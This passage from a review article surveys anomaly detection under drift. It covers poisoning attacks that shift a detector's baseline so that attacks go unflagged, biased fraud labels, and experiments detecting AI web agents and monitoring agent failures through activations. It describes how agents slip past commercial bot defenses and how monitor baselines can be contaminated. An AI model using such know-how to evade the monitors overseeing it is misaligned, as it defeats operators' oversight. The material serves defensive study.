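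They also attacked a running simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. This was harder because the plant's controllers respond to false readings and can shut the plant down before the poisoning is finished. They had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict shutdowns. Using these models, they concealed all four attacks they had designed, although in one case the detector raised a few alerts just before the shutdown, too late to help.

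Several things had changed since 2020, so we can't tell which of them reversed the result. The largest false shift was now one full normal range, while one of the original attacks had been about 23 ranges. The team had also rebuilt the attacks from clean data, because the recordings didn't include the true readings during an attack. They had changed the autoencoder's final layer and how it retrained, too. More sensors can't fully explain the reversal, because the 2022 detectors already modeled three or four signals together.

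The adversary's knowledge of the detector still mattered. When Kravchik and colleagues used poison designed for the autoencoder on another kind of neural network, it failed in all 70 configurations they tried. The poison reduced that network's error on the attack by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack.

A lower threshold also made poisoning harder. On SWaT the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but a threshold that low might cause them in a stream whose normal activity is changing. Running two detectors side by side was another promising defense. In a test on artificial signals, hiding an attack took 8 poison samples against a detector with a short window, 5 against one with a longer window, and 62 against both at once.

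### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how far the baseline has to move. Kloft and Laskov's web attacks lay outside the ball by less than a fifth of its radius, while many of the original SWaT attacks reported values far beyond anything in the training data. Even in the 2022 study's artificial signals, poisoning usually hid larger changes when the false signal stayed within its normal range.

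How easily an adversary can shift the baseline also depends on the kind of detector. An average moves a little toward every point it accepts. The PCA detector learns the directions in which its data vary most, so an adversary can add a direction by making one route erratic. An autoencoder must keep reconstructing the relationships among several signals, and an adversary with one sensor controls only part of each relationship. The 2022 study found that this makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out.

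The update rules were more alike, since all of these detectors left out data they had flagged. But the industrial studies set a stricter test for a successful poisoning, counting it as a failure if it caused false alarms on clean data. On Abilene, poisoning also worsened the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, so some poisonings that worked there might have failed the industrial test.

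The adversary's share of the data is harder to compare because the studies measured it differently. Kloft and Laskov counted the adversary's share of all requests, while Rubinstein and colleagues measured the extra traffic on the links. In the industrial tests, the adversary controlled every reading from one sensor and none from the others. The adversary also had to overcome older data, since the retraining data in the 2020 SWaT tests included a clean stretch ten times as long as the attack. In that study's tests on artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data.

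### Can a drift detector recognize poisoning?

Some systems use a separate drift detector to decide when a model should update. One common design tracks the model's error rate. When the rate rises, the system starts storing recent data, and if the rate rises far enough, the system replaces the model with one trained on those data. An adversary who can inject false data could trigger an unnecessary replacement or delay a necessary one.

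In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue that existing drift detectors cannot tell false changes introduced by an attacker from real ones. They cite Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) on the detectors' assumption that every change comes from the source of the data. Korycki and Krawczyk also distinguish attacks that corrupt individual cases from attacks that imitate a whole new pattern.

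Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the current stream. It signals drift when it can no longer reconstruct new data well, and they modified its training to give corrupted cases less influence. They report that it was highly robust on both fully and sparsely labeled streams. This shows that a detector can resist poisoned data that looks different from real change. But if an adversary imitates a plausible new pattern closely enough, the detector has no such difference to learn, and only reliable labels could expose the attack.

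*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested drift detectors in a system where people check some of the data. The system paired a malware classifier with a detector that picks out files unlike the training data. Human analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files and block any malware among them. To get through, a malicious file must fool the classifier and stay out of those 500.

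The adversary adds a hidden pattern to harmless files, hoping the retrained system will associate the pattern with harmlessness. Analysts correctly label these files harmless. Adding more of these poisoned files usually helps the adversary against a classifier alone, but Yang and colleagues found that it could lower the adversary's success rate against a classifier paired with a drift detector, on both Windows and Android files. The drift detector's autoencoder had to tell the many poisoned files apart in order to reconstruct them. There wasn't enough space for this near the center of the harmless class, so the autoencoder moved files with the pattern outward, where they looked unusual.

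This system retrains on the most unusual files after analysts have labeled them, while the detectors in the earlier experiments retrained on data that had looked normal. Poison therefore has to look unusual enough to be selected for labeling, but the malware that follows has to avoid looking unusual. The system retrained only once, so the experiment didn't test poisoning spread over many updates. It also assumed that the analysts never made a mistake.

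### From success rates to frequency

In all of these experiments, the researchers carried out the attacks themselves. The 50% success rate on backbone traffic is the chance that a flood gets past the detector after someone has spent three weeks poisoning it. To estimate how often this happens, we would also need to know how many people try, which laboratory experiments can't measure. Incident records would probably undercount the successes, because successful poisoning raises no alert and a drift detector may record it as ordinary change.

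Experiments can, however, help to estimate how much effort an attack would take. In the Purdue University thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava sets out to estimate the minimum number of poison samples an adversary would need against a given detector. A high minimum would make attacks less attractive, but it would not show how often adversaries would attempt them, since an adversary with easy access to the data stream may be willing to send thousands of samples.

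## Experiments on adapting to ordinary change in network and fraud data

Most changes that a monitor has to follow have ordinary causes, such as a software update or a new group of customers. The operator still has to notice the change, decide when to retrain, and find out which new activity is harmless. Network researchers have concentrated on noticing change and retraining, usually with data that is already correctly labeled. At a payment company, labels arrive late and nobody checks most transactions.

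### Detecting drift by counting outliers

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes DriftXpert, which classifies network connections as harmless or attacks. A neural network trained on labeled traffic converts each connection's measurements into new numbers that make the two classes easier to separate.

DriftXpert's drift detector works on these numbers and needs no labels. It groups the old traffic into clusters and measures how far each connection lies from the center of its cluster. It then sets a limit at the mean distance plus a chosen number of standard deviations, and counts the connections beyond that limit in the old and the recent traffic:

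outlier ratio = (share of recent connections beyond the limit) / (share of old connections beyond the limit).

A ratio of 1 means outliers are as common as before. The operator decides how far above 1 the ratio must rise before the system retrains.

Zha and colleagues tried this on several months of traffic from a large company's external network, recorded in early 2026. In the cluster that had changed most, 0.9% of old connections were outliers (39 of 4,265), compared with 18.7% of recent ones (1,926 of 10,326), or 20.4 times the old rate.

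Like other detectors that use no labels, this one can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In two of the team's four tests on public data, the "drift" consisted of attacks missing from the old data, and the ratio rose in those tests too.

### Retraining when the detector fires

Once the ratio is high enough, DriftXpert trains a new version of its network on recent traffic. This step does need labels. For the company's traffic, an existing security system supplied the labels and experts checked them. To save work, Zha and colleagues suggest labeling only the connections that have changed. In the second month, these were 1,357 of the 42,875 sampled connections, or about 3%.

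A neural network trained only on recent traffic tends to forget old attacks. In one test on CICIDS-2017, a public collection of network traffic, such a model detected only 0.6% of the old attacks. DriftXpert limits the forgetting by leaving the first layer unchanged and averaging the new weights with the old ones. It also penalizes the new model for representing a connection very differently from the old one.

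The table gives recall before and after the update. "Before" is the same kind of network trained only on old traffic.

| Data | New attacks, before | New attacks, after | Old attacks, before | Old attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017, same types of traffic but different samples | 29.3% | 97.1% | 99.99% | 98.7% |
| CICIDS-2017, new types of attack | 40.3% | 98.8% | 99.98% | 75.4% |
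| CICIDS-2018, same types of traffic but different samples | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 85.3% |
| CICIDS-2018, new types of attack | 25.8% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| Company network, early 2026 | 89.1% | 98.1% | 95.0% | 96.1% |

The results on the public datasets probably overstate the benefit of adapting. Zha and colleagues split those datasets by how different the traffic looked, not by date, so they partly created the gap between old and new traffic themselves. When they split the company's traffic by month, the old network still caught 89% of attacks in the later traffic.

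Recall also does not measure the update's main drawback, which is more false positives on old traffic. The false-positive rate fell from 1.6% to 0.8% on the company's recent traffic but rose from 3.3% to 19.9% on its old traffic. If customers went back to their earlier habits, say after a holiday season, the updated monitor would flag about a fifth of their harmless connections.

A drop in performance can also trigger retraining. The e-commerce risk system in *SHERLOCK* (2025) retrains on new expert-labeled cases when the seven-day average of its main performance indicator falls 5% below its level after the last update. This trigger can catch a change in what traffic means even when the traffic looks the same, as long as someone keeps determining the correct verdicts. But each update resets the reference level, so any loss that the update fails to repair becomes part of the new level.

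Michel and colleagues tried to make retraining less urgent by choosing measurements that drift little. Many of their candidates describe which machines connect to which, because an attacker scanning a network has to contact machines he would otherwise have no reason to contact. They tested these measurements on UGR16, a public dataset of internet traffic, using their own measure of how well detection lasts. In the final test period of one scenario, the stable measurements scored 0.60 and basic traffic measurements scored 0.38. AI agents might weaken this approach, since an agent doing research for its user may also contact many unfamiliar machines.

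### When new behavior and an attack look alike

Park and colleagues, who described the drift-anomaly ambiguity, built a method called AnDri to separate drift from anomalies in time series. AnDri stores a set of normal patterns, each of which can be active or inactive.

AnDri treats a normal pattern as active if enough of the recent data match it, and sets that threshold based on how consistently the pattern appeared in training. It scores each new stretch of data by its distance from the closest active pattern. If no pattern is active, it looks for clusters in the recent data. A cluster that is large enough, and different enough from the known patterns, becomes a new normal pattern. If no cluster qualifies, the new stretch gets the highest possible anomaly score.

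In one example from California highway data, three short anomalies resembled a pattern that was inactive at the time. They were too brief to activate it, so AnDri did not start treating them as normal. When the traffic changed for longer and nothing in a whole window of recent data matched an active pattern, AnDri added a new pattern.

The operator can also set AnDri to wait for a few more readings before it reports an anomaly. This removes some false alarms at the start of a new pattern, when the system doesn't yet have enough data on it, but it also slows the response to real anomalies.

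AnDri's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 on four single-signal datasets, which covered rainfall, highway traffic, server activity and air temperature. It beat all six rival methods that also processed the data as they arrived. Park and colleagues report that its false-positive rate during drift was 76% lower on average. But its best F1-score, with the threshold chosen in hindsight, was only 0.27 to 0.52. Anomalies were rare in most of these datasets, which lowers F1 but not AUROC.

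AnDri resolves the ambiguity by treating persistent behavior as normal. That is reasonable for rainfall, but theft can also persist. The minimum cluster size controls how long a behavior must last to count as normal, and no setting prevents both missed anomalies and false alarms. When Park and colleagues made it very small, accuracy fell at the rainier of two weather stations because AnDri learned short bursts of abnormal rain as normal. A large minimum makes AnDri flag legitimate but short-lived habits.

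### Persistent activity in security logs

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, raise the same worry about computer security. They argue that anomaly detectors may lose sensitivity when abnormal behavior persists, because the behavior can become statistically normal. For example, a program that logs in at perfectly regular intervals all night may fit the learned baseline, although no human user would behave that way. They base this argument on earlier literature, not on their own experiment, which tested whether language models could recognize suspicious logins that existing tools miss.

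They generated login activity on a small test network, condensed it into 75 scenarios, and classed 51 as anomalous and 24 as normal. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. They compared three small open language models with Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, and OpenSearch, which looks for departures from past activity.

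| Detector | Anomalies caught (of 51) | Borderline anomalies caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-OSS did badly mainly because it gave only 22 answers in the required format, 21 of them correct.

The comparison gave the language models an advantage. They read written descriptions of whole scenarios, along with seven hints about what to look for, while Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the log data. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that they didn't test the models without the hints, so they can't attribute the difference to better reasoning. The mix of harmful and normal scenarios was also far from realistic. Llama raised false alarms in two of the 24 normal scenarios (8.3%). At that rate, if only one scenario in 1,000 were harmful,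 about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The hints include very fast interactions, highly regular timing and no breaks for sleep, all of which an honest AI agent might show. A model that follows them has a fixed reference, but in a workplace that uses AI agents, it may flag every agent for not being human. The experiment didn't include honest AI agents, so it can't show how often this would happen.

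### Late and selective labels in card fraud

A bank can in principle resolve the ambiguity by asking the cardholder, but the answer takes time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022) reports that on a real fraud-detection system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within seven to ten days, but cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. Cardholders who ask for their money back typically do so nearly a month after the payment, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). Some never notice the fraud, and others dispute payments for reasons unrelated to fraud.

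Waiting does have one benefit, which is that later payments can help identify earlier fraud. About 70% of the defrauded cards that Nguyen and colleagues studied had at least three more payments within a day of the first fraud. A neural network that used later payments detected fraud better than one that used only earlier payments. For example, a first purchase abroad looks suspicious, but several more in the same area suggest that the cardholder is traveling.

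The labels are selective as well as late. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* how the payment company they worked with labels payments. A model ranks each day's payments by risk, and investigators call the holders of the few cards with the riskiest payments. The cardholders' answers become labels within days. If no one disputes one of the other payments within a set period, such as a month, the company adds it to the training data as genuine. This includes any fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed.

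This process also makes the two kinds of label arrive at different times. A fraud label can arrive as soon as someone confirms the fraud, but most genuine payments get their label only when the waiting period ends, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out. The most recent labels come mainly from payments that the model had already flagged as suspicious.

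Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained one model on investigators' answers and another on the labels that arrived later, then combined their scores. On two real card datasets, this gave substantially more precise alerts than pooling all the labels, and further tests indicated that it reacted faster to drift. The method helps with delayed labels, but it can't correct the label when the company has recorded a fraud as genuine.

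### How missed fraud becomes normal

These labels can mislead a model when one kind of activity grows. Suppose that one in ten rapid bursts of orders is a theft, that investigators can check 100 bursts a month, and that cardholders dispute half of the thefts that investigators don't find. Then honest customers and thieves both start to use AI agents, so bursts become ten times as common.

| Month | Bursts | Thefts | Bursts checked | Thefts found by investigators | Thefts disputed by cardholders | Recorded theft rate |
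|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| June | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 45 | 5.5% |
| July | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5% |

The true theft rate is 10% throughout. In June the investigators check a random tenth of the bursts, and 45 thefts enter the training data labeled as genuine payments. The model now rates a burst as roughly half as risky as before. Suppose another kind of payment has a recorded fraud rate of 7%. In July it ranks above bursts and takes up all the investigators' time, so they check no bursts and 50 thefts enter the training data labeled as genuine.

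Cardholders' disputes keep the recorded rate from falling to zero. If cardholders disputed only a fifth of the thefts, the recorded rate would be 2% in July. Customers whose agents place dozens of orders a week might well overlook an extra one.

A drift detector may miss the problem. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that common detectors that track a model's errors calculate their statistics only from cases with verified labels. If the labels are late, the estimated error is out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is also biased. In July the investigators check no bursts, so they find no mistakes among them.

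Standard accuracy tests can have the same weakness. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze company data, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find couriers who steal orders. Astra counted couriers as thieves if an older risk system had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its model reached an AUROC of 0.93 on later data, but that figure measures agreement with the company's past decisions, which may have missed thieves or punished honest couriers. Astra's instructions had recommended these labels, and Astra described them as proxies.

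Selective checking can bias a model even if nobody records unchecked cases as genuine. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that learns only from the claims it investigates. When the insurer always investigated the claims with the highest predicted risk, the model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however many claims there were. When the insurer chose claims at random but favored riskier ones, the model appeared to learn correctly. The simulations used a simple model, and the general conditions for correct learning remain a conjecture.

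### Random checks and the age of evidence

Random checks also help a bank decide which payments it can safely approve without review. But last month's labels can't establish today's risk by themselves. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that without an assumption about how fast risk changes, the same records are consistent with a current error rate of either 0% or 100%.

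Deng's solution is to state that assumption as a number. A bank may automate a decision only if

(upper estimate of risk from random checks) + (allowed change per day × average age of the checks) ≤ (maximum acceptable risk).

Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of the payments it approves automatically are fraudulent. If risk never changed, 299 random checks that found no fraud would be enough for one test. If risk could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day and the checks were 45 days old on average, the bank would need about 545 such checks. At an average age of 100 days, no number would be enough, because the allowance for change would use up the whole 1%. Deng's full procedure needs more checks than a single test because it tests many thresholds on many dates.

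Deng simulated such checks on three public datasets of payments and cryptocurrency activity. Assuming no change in risk, the method could automate 67% to 84% of decisions, while people still had to review 24% to 46% of cases. The shares overlap because people also check some automated decisions. More frequent checks allowed earlier automation, but beyond a certain point they added more work than they saved.

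### No dataset with a rising share of AI agents

None of these studies reports a dataset in which the share of AI agents grows over time. The public network traffic dates from 2016 to 2018, and the card studies predate agents that shop for their users. The company traffic that Zha and colleagues recorded in 2026 may well include AI agents, but they don't report how many.

We therefore can't infer from the experiments how much recall a monitor would lose as agents went from 1% to 20% of activity, or whether a drift detector would fire before the monitor had learned to treat something harmful as normal. Missed fraud enters the training data the same way no matter who makes the payments, so that problem should also arise with agents, though its size may differ.

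Adapting to AI agents could also require much more labeling by experts. Zha and colleagues expect changed traffic to remain a small share except during major events, such as system migrations, which the operator can usually foresee. But a bank doesn't decide when its customers start using agents. If a fifth of the company's sampled connections had changed, experts would have had to label about 8,600 of them instead of 1,357. To measure these effects, researchers would need data that show month by month whether a person or an agent acted, with verdicts on a random sample of both.

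## Experiments on telling AI agents from people and bots

A website needs a detector that can tell people from agents to record which of them acted. Websites have long run bot detectors, which examine how a visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls, and usually classify the visitor as human or bot. An AI agent that shops for a customer fits neither class. It isn't a person, but a shop that blocks it along with price-copying scripts will lose a sale.

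### The missing class

A two-class detector computes a probability *p* that a session comes from a bot and assigns the remaining 1 − *p* to a human, which leaves no probability for a third kind of visitor. It labels an agent a bot if *p* is above 0.5 and a human otherwise. Its training data contained no agents, so no example fixed the boundary in the region where agents fall. A *p* close to 0.5 doesn't reliably indicate an agent, because a bot that imitates people well can score the same.

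An operator could label agents as bots in the training data so that the detector catches them, but the operator could not then treat a customer's agent differently from a script that copies prices. Another option is open-set recognition, which lets a classifier reject cases that fit none of its known classes. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), this is difficult because the range of possible unknown cases is so large. Adding a class for agents is simpler, but it requires examples of them.

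### 1,025 agent sessions

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) measured how often two-class detectors are wrong and then added the third class. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out ten web tasks, such as logging in, filling in a form and reading Wikipedia pages. Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a browser automation program.

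The human data came from a public collection of mouse recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. Real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to get, so the team simulated 5,000 bot sessions. Some bots never moved the mouse, some moved it mechanically, and 30% imitated people.

The team trained four detectors on people and simulated bots, then ran them on the agent sessions.

| Two-class detector | Agents labeled human | Average probability of "bot" |
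|---|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.63 |
| SAINT, a neural network for tabular data | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost, which adds trees that correct earlier ones | 0% | 0.90 |

XGBoost detected every agent, but it relied on incidental features, such as missing scroll events and clicks with no mouse movement before them. Choudhary and colleagues consider this success brittle because the detector had not learned anything specific to agents.

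They also argue that the gap doesn't depend on their bot simulation, since the human and agent sessions were real. This seems too strong, because the detectors learned where to draw the line between human and bot partly from the simulated bots, and a different simulation could have moved that line. The error also depends heavily on the choice of model, ranging from 0% to 39.1%. We shouldn't read any of these figures as the error rate of a commercial detector.

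The error disappeared when agents were added as a third class. The team trained three models (SAINT, a random forest and one other) ten times each, using different samples with equal numbers of people, bots and agents. In all 30 runs, the models classified every agent in the test data correctly and never labeled a person or bot as an agent. Each run tested only about 154 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for a single run's recall extends down to 97.6%.

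People solving CAPTCHAs don't type or scroll, so a detector could learn to label anyone who types as an agent. Choudhary and colleagues therefore removed every measurement tied to the task and kept nine that describe mouse movement, clicks and timing. The detectors still found all the agents. But people may move the mouse differently when they solve a puzzle than when they shop, and only recordings of people doing the agents' tasks could rule that out.

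The equal class sizes also inflate precision. A smaller detector using only two behavioral measurements had a precision of 99.4% for agents, or roughly one false alarm among 308 people and bots. If agents made up only 1% of visitors, the same false-positive rate would mean that about a quarter of the visitors it labeled as agents were people or bots.

### When agents enter the human baseline

Suppose a website uses a two-class detector to decide which sessions feed its baseline of human behavior. If agents make 10% of visits, people make the rest, and the detector labels 39.1% of agents human, then about 4.2% of the "human" sessions come from agents. In the earlier example of a site that counts requests per minute, a share above about 3.5% was enough to hide the thief.

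This is an inference that Choudhary and colleagues did not test. It assumes that the misclassified agents make requests as fast as other agents. By the detector's measurements, they click and move the mouse like people, but this is weak evidence of how many pages they request. If they also resembled people in everything the baseline measures, they would hardly change it.

The detector could also get worse if it retrains on its own labels. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls this "self-poisoning": as the data change, a model's labels become less reliable, and training on them reinforces its mistakes. A bot detector that labels some agents human might label more of them human after retraining. Choudhary and colleagues used fixed, correct labels, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

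Commercial systems do have the components that such feedback requires. Cloudflare protects websites from attacks, and its *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) describes a continuously updated baseline of normal traffic for each site. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* adds that Cloudflare now continuously retrains the model behind its bot scores on live traffic. Each new version first runs beside the old one without affecting visitors, and Cloudflare holds it back if it would score real people worse. This check should protect people from unfair blocking, but it would be less useful for finding agents that the records already count as people. Neither post reports that agents have contaminated a baseline.

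A third class would reduce this contamination but not remove it, because some sessions have more than one actor. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore report from Cloudflare's data that behavior often shifts from human to agent and back within one session. If a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant, for example, any single label for that session is partly wrong.

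### A signal from the software

Choudhary and colleagues expected to recognize agents by their rhythm, a pause while the model reads a page and then a burst of actions. They designed four measurements to capture this. But when they removed measurements one at a time, they could drop all four without missing an agent.

The last two measurements needed were mouse-movement events per second and the variation in how long each click lasts. A person using a mouse produces many movement events and clicks of uneven length. Playwright sends commands straight to the browser, which produces few movement events and clicks of nearly identical length. The three-class detector caught all 1,274 test sessions with disguised mouse movement, including 524 that replayed recorded human movements, because Playwright still carried out the actions.

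So the detector recognizes the software that operates the browser, not the model's reasoning. It would probably still detect a new model that uses the same software, but it might miss a model it now detects if that model switched to different software.

That software is already changing. Choudhary and colleagues name two popular agent frameworks, Browser Use and Stagehand, as examples of tools that run on Playwright. But Browser Use's *We switched from Playwright to CDP* (2025) had already announced a complete move to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which Playwright itself uses to control Chrome. Browserbase's *Why we’re graduating from Playwright* explains a similar move for Stagehand. Choudhary and colleagues tested only Playwright, but they expect the signal to survive in other tools that use the DevTools Protocol and to disappear if an agent controls the computer another way.

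Other signs of automation have vanished after routine software updates. Castle's *Why a classic CDP bot detection signal suddenly stopped working* traces one loss to two changes that Google made to Chrome's JavaScript engine in May 2025. DataDome's *How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect* describes the same loss and a second one that followed a Playwright update in June. Both companies sell bot detection that they say doesn't depend on these signals, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the software changes are public. The lost signals were technical markers rather than mouse behavior. If a routine update also changed how agents move the mouse, a three-class detector could suddenly start to misclassify a whole family of agents, with no attacker involved.

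### Seven agents on the same tasks as people

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had people and agents do the same tasks, which addresses the main weakness of the CAPTCHA data. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions, and 56 students completed 546 in total.

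The website recorded browser fingerprints, which are properties of the visitor's browser and device such as screen size and installed fonts, and behavioral fingerprints, which describe typing, scrolling and mouse movement. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern typed with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far shorter than the students' gaps. All seven agents moved the pointer to each click in a single jump. Choudhary and colleagues would have predicted that Browser Use, which no longer ran on Playwright, would do this.

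The FP-Agent classifier had eight classes, one for each agent and one for humans. Its F1-score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with behavior alone and 1.000 with both. The scores fell when Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behavior only | F1, behavior and browser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
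| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The F1 score here also falls when the classifier confuses one agent with another, so the drop doesn't show how many agents passed as people. Browser fingerprints seem to make up for the drop, possibly in part because the classifier recognized the few laboratory computers that ran the local agents. The students used their own devices. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could share browser fingerprints in practice.

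Instructions can also change an agent's behavior. Claude normally filled in a text field in one step, but it typed the text in the forum task, where the prompt asked for keystrokes. No other agent changed its method. A baseline for Claude's typing could therefore become outdated because a user worded a request differently.

Detection speed matters if a website operator wants to act during a visit. With behavior alone, the classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best accuracy, by which time most agents had finished their tasks. Adding browser fingerprints cut the time needed to about one minute.

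FP-Agent also has no class for agents it wasn't trained on, so it would have to assign an eighth agent to one of its seven agent classes or to the human class. Wang and colleagues say that new agents can be added with fresh training data, but someone first has to notice that a new agent exists. The same applies to Choudhary and colleagues' agent class, which contained only Claude.

### Comparison with commercial defenses

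Wang and colleagues compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free bot management, switching on both of Cloudflare's controls for AI bots. FP-Agent detected all seven agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus was probably blocked because it declares its identity to Cloudflare, but other agents can operate without declaring theirs.

The comparison favored FP-Agent, which had been trained on these seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known AI crawlers. The comparison is also out of date, because two months after the FP-Agent study appeared, Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced a system that tracks behavior through a whole session.

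Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, also found that website defenses can fail to stop agents that a classifier can recognize. They sent six agents to test websites with a range of defenses, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, passed every defense, and so did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models they tried. Yet a classifier that used network and browser properties, but no behavioral data, told the agents, older automation tools and people apart with 99.3% accuracy. The human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, so this figure may not hold for the public.

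None of these agents was designed mainly to avoid detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable* (2026) reports that an agent built for that purpose got past existing commercial defenses on 71 of 80 benchmark tasks.

### Detection over time

The experiments show little about how long a detector stays accurate. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source agents and saw little change in most commercial ones, but ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints during the study. Nobody in these studies trained a detector on one season's agents and tested it on the next season's. Such a test would show how quickly agents begin to pass as people, and so how often an operator needs new labeled examples to keep them out of the human baseline.

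## Experiments on detectors that learn from AI agents' own activity

A company that can distinguish its AI agents' activity from its staff's can give the agents their own baseline. It can build this baseline from agent traces, which record an agent's steps, including its tool calls and their results. Researchers have tested such baselines mostly by changing one thing, such as the agent's model or tools, and measuring how much worse the detector gets.

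### A baseline of successful runs

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for agents that fail without raising an error. Their main agent ran on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and handled customer service for a simulated airline and shop, with another model playing the customer. A run counted as successful if it left the company's database in the right state. In most failed runs, the agent gave up and handed the customer over to a human, so these tests concern failures, not attacks.

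The detector's baseline comes entirely from successful runs, which serve as a fixed reference set. Before each step, the detector records the agent's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes text. There are 4,096 of them at the layer that Naagarajan and Streif used. For each one, the detector calculates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over all steps of the successful runs. It then scores a new step with activations *h* by

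*z* = √(mean of [(*h* − μ)/σ]²),

taking the mean over all 4,096 numbers. An ordinary step scores about 1. A run gets the score of its most unusual step, and the monitor raises an alert if that score is higher than those of 90% of the runs in the reference set.

For comparison, Naagarajan and Streif also built a text detector. It converts the text an agent wrote during a run into a single list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far that list is from the average for successful runs.

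On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, the activations gave an AUROC of 0.787 and the text gave 0.551. The number of steps alone gave 0.716, because failed runs tended to take more steps. After a statistical correction for transcript length, the activations still gave 0.679.

The baseline didn't need much data. In a smaller set of runs, the AUROC from activations stayed above 0.8 when Naagarajan and Streif cut the reference set from 21 successful runs to five. The monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) learned normal ranges from 20 runs of each program it watched, and using fewer runs mainly raised its false alarms. An operator could rebuild a baseline for a new agent quickly if someone can tell which runs succeeded.

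### A stale baseline

Naagarajan and Streif imitated an agent that changes after deployment by letting the model sometimes choose a less probable next word, where before it had always chosen the most probable one. This made its behavior more varied. They produced 150 new airline runs this way and scored them against the old baseline and a new one.

| Agent | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.818 |
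| Changed | Original | 0.793 |
| Changed | Rebuilt from the changed agent's successful runs | 0.814 |

The loss is small and may not come from staleness at all. The 0.818 matches another of the paper's results, for which the baseline apparently included the same successful runs that were later scored against it. This overlap makes successful runs look more normal than they should. On the airline and shop runs together, removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.781, a bigger drop than the one in the table. The old baseline had no overlap with the changed agent's runs, but the rebuilt one may have. AUROC also doesn't measure false alarms at a fixed threshold, which the more varied behavior could have increased.

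### Failed runs in the reference set

An operator who selects successful runs by their outcomes will sometimes include a failure by mistake. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of such mistakes by adding failed runs to a reference set of 21 successes. The AUROC from activations barely changed, from 0.842 with a clean set to 0.849 when failures made up 30% of the set. The AUROC from text fell only slightly at 9% failures, from 0.857 to 0.844, but dropped to 0.753 at 30%.

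The paper attributes the difference to how each detector calculates its baseline. The activation baseline is an average over steps, and a failed run usually proceeds normally until the agent gives up, so it adds mostly normal steps. The text baseline is an average over runs. Each failed run contributes one list of numbers, which reflects the distinctive language of giving up and pulls the average toward failure.

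The activation baseline's resistance therefore depends on the failures being brief. Naagarajan and Streif added ordinary failures to the set, but an adversary who could choose which runs to add would prefer runs that were unusual at every step.

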